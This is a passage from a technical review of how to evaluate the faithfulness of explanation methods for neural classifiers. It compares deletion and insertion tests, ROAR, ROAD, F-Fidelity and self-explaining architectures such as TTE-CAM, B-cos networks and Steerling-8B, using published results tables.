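| In the map's order | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| In random order | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

Insertion reverses the process, starting from a blurred image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur for insertion because sharp-edged pieces on a plain background can look like objects. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often guess the missing details from a small blurred region.

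On ResNet-50, RISE had a better deletion score (0.108) than LIME (0.122) or Grad-CAM (0.123), and the best insertion score of the three (0.727). But RISE builds its maps from changes in the network's output when pixels are darkened, and the deletion test measures much the same changes, so it may favour RISE over methods that work in other ways.

Both tests use only the order in which the map ranks the pixels. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) shrank the bright area of a map to a small spot without changing either score, because the ranking stayed the same. They also proposed measuring the correlation between a region's score in the map and the change in the model's confidence when they mask that region. On photographs of birds, this correlation was 0.57 for RISE and 0.35 for Grad-CAM. When they started from a blurred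 image and restored regions instead, both correlations were slightly negative. A region's brightness in the map may therefore not be proportional to its effect on the model's confidence.

### Damaged images and telltale holes

A masked image is an out-of-distribution input, which can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, but the original network could not use it. A steep fall in accuracy in a masking test may thus be weak evidence that the hidden pixels were important.

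Gomez and colleagues looked for the same problem in the internal features of a ResNet-50. They plotted the features of 100 bird photographs at different stages of masking, along with those of 500 unmodified photographs. With 40% of the image masked, the features were already well away from those of the unmodified photographs, while those of blurred images seemed to stay closer. The plot compresses many dimensions into two, so it shows the distances only roughly.

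The shape of the hidden area can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test removes the object's pixels. If they are all replaced with grey, a network trained on the resulting images can learn the answer from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy then stays high, and the test gives the map a bad score even though it marked the object correctly.

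Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after removal and filling, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second to the extent that the filled image hides the mask.

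In the left-or-right task, suppose the remaining pixels contain no information and the mask fully reveals the side, providing one bit of information. With grey filling, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling completely conceals the mask, the third term is 1, the total is 0, and a classifier can only guess.

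Real masks can reveal a lot about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without any pixel values. With masks from one explanation method, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images. The formula describes what a retrained network could learn from the masks, but a frozen classifier has had no chance to learn this.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

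Hooker and colleagues' answer to the first problem is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which has four steps:

1. Compute an explanation map for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, such as 50%, with the average colour in every image.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in favour of the explanation method.

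They applied this to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. A second version of the test kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the others. Together, the two versions required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 ResNet-50 networks, five for each altered dataset.

They tested three basic methods: gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant that blocks negative gradients on the way back through the network. They also combined each method's maps for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad averages these maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. Random and edge-filter rankings, which don't depend on any network, serve as baselines.

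| Ranking | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.1% | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge filter | 71.6% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradients | 71.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 71.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 41.6% | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad of gradients | 39.2% | 10.4% | 53.4% |

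Removing the pixels that the basic methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. The main exception was Guided Backprop with 10% of pixels removed, which did slightly better than random on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help much, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

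The last column shows the keeping test, in which a network is trained only on the pixels a method ranks highest. If the method finds the most informative pixels, that network should do well. Networks trained on VarGrad's top 10% were less accurate than networks trained on a random 10%, whereas those trained on the basic methods' top 10% were more accurate. Hooker and colleagues consider this test weaker than the removal test because most methods' scores are close together. On ImageNet, though, it nearly reverses the removal test's ranking, so whether VarGrad or Integrated Gradients looks better depends on whether the top pixels are removed or kept.

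### What the retrained network can show

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they test are not the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant with other pixels that contain the same information.

Redundancy is a serious problem for ROAR if the aim is to explain a frozen model. Suppose a model has three features, $x_1=z+\eta$, $x_2=z-\eta$ and $x_3=\eta$, where $\eta$ is noise and the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. A frozen model that computes $x_1-x_3$ gets $z$ exactly, so it is always right. With $x_3$ set to zero, it computes $z+\eta$, and its accuracy falls to 75% if $z$ and $\eta$ are independent and have the same normal distribution with mean zero. An explanation that ranks $x_3$ as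 important to this model is therefore correct. But a model retrained without $x_3$ can compute $x_1+x_2$ and again be right every time, so $x_3$ would count as unimportant under ROAR.

A similar problem affects the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining. Only four of its 16 features contain information about the label, but all 16 share a source of noise. The researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and they treat this as an error of the test. But accuracy fell because the linear model they fitted uses those 12 features to cancel the shared noise. With retraining, accuracy held up until they began removing the four informative features, which correctly shows where the information about the label is.

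ROAR is therefore better understood as a test of the data. *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as an indicator of how well an explanation method identifies a dataset's key features, and Rong and colleagues' formula supports this reading because it concerns the information left in the altered images. The test is useful for questions such as whether the background of a set of medical scans reveals the diagnosis, but not for an auditor examining one model's decision.

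Even when ROAR is used as a test of the data, its scores depend partly on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two masks that contain no information about any model. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71.0% accuracy. Removing a random rectangle of the same area left them with 28.2%. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels that look much like the missing ones, but a large rectangle can hide the whole bird. So if a mask lowers accuracy more than removing random pixels does, that is weak evidence that the original network used what was removed.

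Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several explanation methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another smoothing filter improved it in 74. They also give a small example in which processing erases everything a map reveals about the model and still improves the map's score. The label is the value of the first of two pixels, and the original map marks whichever pixel the model uses. A processed map that always marks the first pixel scores better, because removing that pixel always removes the label from the input.

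Some improvements from blurring may be real. A noisy map may contain useful information that is missed when only the top pixels are selected, and blurring can make the right region easier to select. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias because it contains no such information.

### ROAD: better filling instead of retraining

ROAD (RemOve And Debias), by Rong and colleagues, leaves the classifier frozen and makes the removed pixels less conspicuous. It estimates each removed pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 and the diagonal ones are all 0.4, the new value is 2.2/6 + 1.6/12 = 0.5. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little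 random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled-in pixels by their regularity.

Rong and colleagues trained a small network to identify which pixels had been filled in. It made almost no mistakes when the removed pixels were replaced with a single colour, and many more when they were replaced using ROAD. They then ranked eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 by removing either the most relevant pixels first or the least relevant first. The table gives the correlations between the resulting rankings.

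| Rankings compared | Single colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, frozen | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and frozen, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and frozen, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When masked pixels were filled with a single colour, a method's rank in one test did not predict its rank in the other. For example, SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods when the most relevant pixels were masked first and the best when the least relevant were masked first. With ROAD's filling, it was the best in both tests. Retraining also made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues leave it out. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

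For explaining a particular model, it matters more that ROAD tests the frozen classifier itself. But agreement between two tests does not make either correct, since they may share a bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD scores too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. Filling in removed pixels also works best when the gaps are scattered. Removing a whole object leaves a smooth patch, which may still be unlike anything in the training data.

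### Models trained to accept masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) prepares a classifier for masked inputs by fine-tuning a copy of it on images with randomly chosen parts missing. These masks don't depend on the image or on any explanation, so their shape carries no information about the class. The same copy can be used to test every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each one.

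During the test, F-Fidelity removes a random selection of the highest-ranked pixels, and never more than were removed from an image during the copy's training. If that limit is 10% of a 224 by 224 image, F-Fidelity removes at most about 5,018 pixels. When an explanation marks half the image, that is a fifth of the marked pixels, even if the test would otherwise remove half of them, or 12,544.

To find out which test is most reliable, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct order they knew, so they took a map from an established method and replaced increasing shares of it with noise, from none to all. A good test should rank the maps from least to most noisy. The table shows the results when the most relevant pixels were removed first. A score of 1 means that a test ranked the maps in the correct order, and −1 means that it ranked them in exactly the reverse order. All the classifiers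 were ResNets.

| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR almost always ranked noisier Grad-CAM maps above cleaner ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage through the mask's shape and possible problems in training. A Grad-CAM mask often has roughly the shape of the object, and noise breaks that shape up, so leakage could explain the reversed ranking. Song and colleagues found the opposite bias, which favours smooth masks over noisy ones. Which bias is stronger may depend on the dataset and the method.

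Like F-Fidelity, R-Fidelity removes random selections of the marked pixels, but it uses the original classifier without fine-tuning. It matched F-Fidelity in three of the four columns. Most of the improvement over plain removal seems to come from removing fewer pixels at a time, which an auditor can do with a frozen model. F-Fidelity was clearly better only in the second column, and there it tests the fine-tuned copy rather than the original classifier. Ranking noisy versions of one map is also easier than ranking maps from different methods, which can be wrong in different ways.

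Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the mismatch by deploying the same model that they test. They object that ROAR measures a "proxy model", so it cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to the deployed model. Their solution applies to RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. Such models are usually trained with only 12% to 15% of words masked, and fine-tuning may leave them unable to handle masks at all.

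During fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues leave half of the texts in each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each of the others. The model learns its task and how to handle missing words at the same time. To test an explanation, they mask the 10% of tokens it ranks highest, compute a new explanation for the masked text, mask another 10%, and continue until every token is masked. An explanation counts as faithful if masking the tokens it ranks highest hurts the model's performance more than masking random tokens. Recomputing the explanation at each step matters because a word can become important once a similar word has been masked.

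At each step, a statistical test checks for inputs that are still out of distribution by comparing the model's internal features with those for randomly masked texts. The test can find such inputs but cannot prove that there are none. On 16 datasets, explanations that mask words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. This fits with the training, since masked text is no longer out of distribution for these models.

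This approach suits a team that has not yet deployed its model, because fine-tuning a classifier already in use would produce a different one.

Madsen and colleagues also include a method that searches for the masking order with the best faithfulness score. This makes sense if the score defines faithfulness. But because the method searches for a high score, getting one on the same test is not independent evidence that the explanation is good.

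### T-TAME against RISE and Grad-CAM

The same concern applies to T-TAME, whose explainer is trained to keep a frozen classifier confident when its map masks the image. Average drop measures almost the same thing, so the explainer's design gives it an advantage on this test. Ntrougkas and colleagues also chose the training settings by average drop and increase in confidence with 15% of the pixels visible. They chose them using 2,000 ImageNet images and used 2,000 different ones for the final comparison, so the explainer was not tuned on the test images.

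ROAD was not used to make these choices, so it is the more independent test. Ntrougkas and colleagues report the frozen classifier's average confidence, in percent, after removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. Confidence should fall when the most relevant pixels are removed first and stay high when the least relevant are removed first.

| Network | Method | Average drop, 50% visible (lower is better) | Average drop, 15% visible (lower is better) | Increase in confidence, 15% visible (higher is better) | ROAD, most relevant first (lower is better) | ROAD, least relevant first (higher is better) |
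|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 58.65 | 84.15 | 2.20 | 21.40 | 71.22 |
| | RISE | 42.42 | 78.70 | 4.45 | 22.78 | 76.08 |
| | T-TAME | 36.50 | 73.29 | 5.60 | 17.74 | 73.50 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 29.28 | 78.61 | 3.40 | 25.95 | 80.35 |
| | RISE | 36.31 | 82.05 | 3.20 | 23.80 | 80.58 |
| | T-TAME | 27.88 | 78.58 | 4.90 | 25.83 | 75.35 |
| ViT-B-16 | Grad-CAM | 40.74 | 73.11 | 5.40 | 29.29 | 78.49 |
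| | RISE | 31.94 | 79.56 | 6.85 | 38.77 | 82.81 |
| | T-TAME | 23.64 | 72.89 | 9.40 | 26.48 | 81.60 |

T-TAME did better than RISE in 16 of 18 comparisons on average drop and increase in confidence, across three thresholds and three networks. RISE was slightly ahead in the other two, both on VGG-16 with the whole map as a mask. On ROAD, T-TAME did better in only two of six comparisons. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, it was clearly better on VGG-16 and ViT-B-16, but RISE was better on ResNet-50 (23.80 against 25.83). When the least relevant pixels were removed first, RISE was better on all three networks.

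We would expect this pattern if T-TAME's lead came partly from training and tuning on similar measures, but the pattern doesn't prove it. ROAD also differs in how it fills in the removed pixels and how many it removes. Ntrougkas and colleagues offer another explanation for ResNet-50, where T-TAME did worse than Grad-CAM when the least relevant pixels were removed first. They say T-TAME's maps for this model are too smooth and rank the less important pixels in a noisy order. The training loss could contribute to this, since it pushes the scores of unimportant areas towards zero and does little to reward ranking those areas correctly.

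Some of the differences are also very small. On ResNet-50 with 15% of the pixels visible, T-TAME's average drop was only 0.03 points below Grad-CAM's. The model's confidence increased on 98 of 2,000 images (4.90%) with T-TAME and on 68 (3.40%) with Grad-CAM. The published tables contain no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how many of the small leads would hold on other images.

RISE leads on ResNet-50, but it needs 8,000 forward passes per map, while T-TAME needs one. That much computation is practical for a single disputed decision, and RISE is the better choice there on these scores. For a service that explains many predictions, T-TAME's results on VGG-16 and ViT-B-16 are good enough to make it attractive.

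### Why the criteria disagree

Tests can give conflicting scores even when none of them is faulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations of one prediction in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the loss of confidence when the model is given only the parts an explanation selects, so a low value is better. Comprehensiveness is the loss when those parts are removed, so a high value is better. Average drop is close to sufficiency, and deletion is close to comprehensiveness.

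For example, a classifier might be 0.90 confident that a photograph shows a cat on a sofa. One explanation selects the cat's head and another its body.

| Selected part | Confidence with only this part | Confidence without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Body | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The head is the better explanation by sufficiency because it is stronger evidence on its own. When the head is hidden, however, the body and the sofa can largely replace it, so the body is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct for the same frozen model, and a better way of filling the hidden areas would not make them agree.

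Infidelity, the third criterion, treats an explanation's scores $\phi$ as predictions. Suppose $s(x)$ is the model's confidence for the input $x$, and a random change $\delta$, with the value $\delta_j$ at pixel $j$, is subtracted from that input. The map predicts that confidence will fall by the sum of $\phi_j\delta_j$, while the actual fall is $\Delta$. Infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions:

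$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\Big(\sum_j\phi_j\delta_j-\Delta\Big)^2\Big],\qquad \Delta=s(x)-s(x-\delta)$$

Multiplying all the scores in a map by ten doesn't change its deletion score, because the pixels keep the same ranking, but it can greatly change the infidelity, because the map then predicts effects ten times as large.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. In their view, a general requirement of faithfulness doesn't settle these choices, so researchers have to justify them by what the explanation is for. Their framework covers only tests of a fixed model and leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model.

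The main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, giving the principal reasons. A bank has proposed choosing these reasons by their average contribution to the model's score, calculated with a form of Shapley values. The legal setting supports some parts of this procedure, such as a short list of reasons, but does not settle every mathematical choice. An auditor who picks the criterion only after seeing the scores can often find one that favours the preferred explanation, so auditors should choose and justify the criterion before the test.

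## Retraining part of a model so that it explains itself

An auditor has to take a finished model as it is, but a team that can still change its model can make every prediction pass through the explanation. The change can be as small as swapping two steps in the last layer or as large as training a new model from scratch. Whether the explanation still applies to the original model depends on which weights change and how much the predictions change.

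### Swapping two steps

*TTE-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) converts pretrained medical image classifiers without any further training. A ResNet-50 normally averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, and a final layer then turns the averages into class scores. TTE-CAM applies the final layer's weights at every position first, which gives one map per class, and then averages each map to get the class score. As in CAM, the order doesn't change the score because both steps are linear. If a feature has values of 4 and 2 at two positions and a weight of 0.5, averaging first gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and weighting first gives 2 and 1, which also average to 1.5.

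The converted network therefore keeps the original's weights and makes the same predictions, apart from rounding. The map therefore describes the original model. The converted networks were 89.9% accurate at detecting diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina and 95.3% accurate at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The original networks must have had the same accuracy, given the algebra.

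The maps are identical to those of CAM, which computes them after the prediction. On the retina photographs, the share of the ten highest-ranked regions that matched marked lesions was 0.33 for both methods, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The scores varied so much between images (a standard deviation of about 0.28) that this gap means little. On the X-rays, all the methods put only 12% to 13% of their activation inside the areas that doctors had marked.

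Identical maps of the same function are equally faithful, whatever the method is called. Djoumessi and Berens nevertheless count CAM among the post-hoc methods, whose maps they call "inherently unfaithful" because they do not determine the output. The benefit of the conversion is practical, since the software produces a map with every prediction. The conversion works for networks such as ResNet and DenseNet, which already end in an averaging step and a linear layer, but not for VGG, which had to be retrained before CAM could explain it.

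*Soft-CAM* (2025), an earlier method by the same researchers, retrains the network with a layer of this kind. It reports that this produces better maps than post-hoc methods on three medical datasets and maintains classification performance. TTE-CAM cannot improve on CAM in this way, because better maps would require different weights and would therefore describe a different network.

### One network, two last layers

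A map can add up exactly to the class score and still highlight the wrong part of the image. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on grass. The network has one feature for fur, with a value of 2 on the cat, and one for greenness, with a value of 3 on the grass. The score for "cat" is 1 × fur, and the score for "dog" is 0.5 × fur. Now suppose we add 1 × greenness to both scores.

| Last layer | Cat's part of the "cat" map | Grass's part of the "cat" map | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Probability of "cat" |
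|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| With greenness added | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the two classifiers give the same probabilities for every photograph, but their "cat" maps highlight different places. Subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map removes the discrepancy, because both classifiers then give 1 for the cat and 0 for the grass.

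Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, built two equivalent last layers of this kind for a real network. They tested the maps on a grid of photographs from different classes, measuring the share of a map's positive evidence that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. The share was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other, although their predictions were identical.

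Ordinary training leaves this choice open. Cross-entropy uses the softmax, so adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the loss. Binary cross-entropy judges each class separately. If $y_k$ is the score for class $k$, $c$ is the correct class and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the two losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log\frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}},\qquad L_{\mathrm{BCE}}=-\log\sigma(y_c)-\sum_{k\neq c}\log\big(1-\sigma(y_k)\big)$$

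Under binary cross-entropy, evidence that raises every score also raises the penalty for the wrong classes, so training has a reason to remove it.

To measure the effect, Gairola and colleagues froze networks pretrained in several ways and trained only a new classification layer, which held less than 10% of the weights. The table gives localisation scores for ResNet-50 networks on the photograph grids. The explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. CLIP learns from images with captions, and the other three pretraining methods use images without labels.

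| Pretraining | Last layer trained with cross-entropy | Last layer trained with binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of pretraining. For three vision transformers, Chefer and colleagues' relevance method gained between 4.4 and 15.7 points, while accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Attention rollout gained up to 4.8 points, which is puzzling because a new last layer should not affect it. Rollout multiplies attention weights, which are all in the frozen part of the model. The version tested may have used some information from the output. Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on ordinary networks.

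With DINO features and Integrated Gradients, replacing a single linear layer with three B-cos layers raised localisation from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Adding ordinary layers instead lowered localisation on the photograph grids.

Gairola and colleagues describe these changes as better explanations, but a localisation score measures only whether a map falls on the object. Networks with differently trained last layers are different classifiers, and each map may be faithful to the classifier it explains. Training a last layer takes little computation, so a team building on a frozen network can use the result.

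### Adding attention to fixed features

Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, insert a small module between a network's features and its last layer. The module, BLA for short, selects which of the 49 positions in a 7 by 7 feature map the classifier may use. It computes a score for the feature vector $f_i$ at each position with a learned vector $u$, caps the score at zero and applies a softmax:

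$$\ell_i=\min(u^\top f_i,\,0),\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\theta\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta\ell_j}}$$

The experiments use $\theta=0.1$. With this value, four positions that score 3, 0.5, −10 and −30 before capping get weights of 0.41, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.02. The classifier uses these weights during training. After training, it keeps only the positions whose capped score is zero, which are the first two in this example, and averages their features equally. The number of selected positions can therefore differ between images.

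Baumhauer and colleagues also tried adding a global vector, as Jetley and colleagues had done. The module then produced scores of around −1,000 and selected a single position. The cap probably explains this. A global vector adds the same amount to every score, which an ordinary softmax would cancel. With the cap, that amount can push all the scores below zero, where the cap has no effect and only the highest score counts.

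The main experiments froze the features of an EfficientNet-B0 network and trained either the module alone or the module and the last layer together. The table gives averages over 20 runs for versions that during training also ignored positions with low weights.

| Version | Weights that training changes | Accuracy, cats and dogs | Accuracy, 120 dog breeds | Loss, 120 dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
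| Original classifier | – | 99.12% | 83.57% | 0.53 |
| BLA, trained jointly | Module and last layer | 99.05% | 82.69% | 1.13 |
| BLA, added to a fixed classifier | Module only | 99.02% | 82.65% | 1.06 |

Accuracy hardly fell, but the loss on dog breeds doubled, so the predicted probabilities changed much more than the number of correct answers. This happened even when every original weight stayed fixed. Freezing the weights does not preserve the model's behaviour if a new module changes the last layer's input.

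The module describes the new classifier accurately in one respect, because features at unselected positions cannot reach the last layer. But each feature vector summarises a large part of the photograph, so an unselected area can still influence the prediction through the feature vectors at nearby selected positions.

To keep the original predictions, Baumhauer and colleagues suggest running the original classifier without the module and showing the module's output only as an explanation. The module is then a trained explainer, and its maps need testing like those of any other explainer. Unlike T-TAME, which uses the frozen classifier's predictions as its training target, the module learned from the correct labels, so it may highlight evidence for the right class when the classifier predicted a wrong one.

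To check this use, they compared the module's maps with LIME scores for the original classifier. The average rank correlation was 0.37 for cats and dogs, 0.47 for dog breeds and 0.37 for bird species, while CAM's was 0.47, 0.33 and 0.08 respectively. The module's correlations are moderate, and LIME is itself approximate. They also come from the jointly trained version, so they do not directly test a module added to a fixed classifier. In a separate study, 62 volunteers found BLA's maps more reasonable than Grad-CAM's in 71% of cases and less reasonable in 14%, which is evidence that the maps are plausible.

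### Fine-tuning every layer

B-cosification changes the whole network. It builds on *B-cos Networks* (2022), which replaces ordinary linear steps with a version that depends on how well the input $x$ matches the weights $w$. In the form that B-cosification uses, the step is

$$f(x)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,w^\top x$$

With $B=1$, this is an ordinary linear step. With $B=2$, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.9 produces 90% of the linear output, while one with a cosine of 0.1 produces 10%. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they detect. For any one image, the whole network is equivalent to multiplying the image by a single matrix $W(x)$, so each pixel has a contribution to the output, and without bias terms these contributions sum to the output.

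In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) avoid training such a network from scratch by starting from existing weights. They first rewrite the existing network in B-cos form with $B=1$, which leaves every prediction unchanged. B-cos networks use six colour channels, the usual three and their opposites, so, for example, a weight of 2 on a standardised red value of 0.6 becomes weights of 1 and −1 on 0.6 and −0.6. The result is 1.2 either way.

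They then set $B$ to 2, remove the biases and fine-tune all the weights with up to 90 passes through ImageNet. These steps do change the predictions. The table includes ordinary networks that received the same extra training. The localisation score is measured on a 3 by 3 grid of photographs, where evenly spread evidence would score 11%.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ordinary network with extra training | Accuracy, B-cosified | Localisation, original | Localisation, B-cosified |
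|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 71.5% | 21.2% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 24.8% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 24.2% | 91.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 20.2% | 91.2% |

Arya and colleagues converted 12 networks, including vision transformers, and five became more accurate than the originals. But extra training explains much of this gain. When the ordinary networks were given equal training, they were more accurate than the converted ones in 10 of 12 cases, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Extra training also explains most of the loss for the newer ResNet-50, since the ordinary version lost 3.2 points and the converted (B-cosified) version lost 3.6.

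The large gains in localisation depend on details that cannot be detected from accuracy. The order of averaging and weighting makes no difference in TTE-CAM, but it matters with a B-cos layer because the layer is not linear. Averaging before the last layer reduced ResNet-18's localisation from 86.8% to 63.8%, while its accuracy stayed at 71.5%.

Similar accuracy does not show that a converted classifier makes the same individual predictions as the original. A converted CLIP model is a better test of how well a new network can imitate an old one, because Arya and colleagues trained it to reproduce the original's internal descriptions of images. CLIP can classify images by comparing them with written class names. The converted model imitated the original closely on images like the ImageNet photographs used in the conversion, but poorly on many other kinds. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 59%,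 compared with 60% for the original. On car models, accuracy fell from 54% to 37% after conversion, on handwritten digits from 58% to 38%, and on traffic signs from 35% to 21%.

The contributions therefore describe the converted network. They break down its output exactly, but they may not predict the effect of removing a pixel, because that also changes the matrix $W(x)$ for all the remaining pixels. Arya and colleagues also report that these maps locate objects better than post-hoc methods, but they computed the post-hoc maps on the original networks. That comparison may help a team choose a model and explanation together, but it does not show which map is more faithful to a given network.

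### Building explanations in from the start

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against explaining opaque models after training in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the original model in every case would make the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of past offences. Her argument is strongest for models that a person can follow from start to finish, such as short lists of rules. Adding an attention map to a network with millions of weights doesn't let a person follow it in this way.

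Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, applies a similar idea to language. Its Steerling-8B has 8 billion weights and links each output to words in the prompt, to concepts and to similar training texts. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, call the two conditions in their definition of faithfulness "agreement" and "validity". If $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that an attribution predicts in the score of output token $y$ after an intervention, and $\Delta\ell_y$ is the actual change, agreement requires

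$$\lvert\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y\rvert\le\xi$$

for a stated tolerance $\xi$. Validity requires that training prepared the model for that intervention. Suppose an attribution predicts that hiding "terrible" will lower a score by 2.0, and the score falls by 1.8. This satisfies agreement with a tolerance of 0.3, but it satisfies validity only if the model learned to handle hidden words.

Steerling-8B learns by filling in text in which a random share of the tokens is hidden, so the marker for a hidden token comes to mean that no information is available at that position. To score a word in the prompt, Madsen and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients along a path from the marker to the word. Training included both ends of this path many times but never the blends between them, so validity is less certain for those blends than Madsen and colleagues suggest. None of the four interpretability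 measures they track during training tests whether these scores predict the effect of hiding a word.

For concepts, the model divides the features $h$ that determine the next token into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, combines more than 33,000 named concepts, such as topics or tones of writing. The second, $\hat u$, combines three times as many unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. But the sum is exact for any choice of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, since $\varepsilon$ makes up the difference, so the breakdown is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small and the names fit the concepts. After a second stage of training, the named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. Removing $\varepsilon$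 would have raised this to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$ because the model performed much worse without it.

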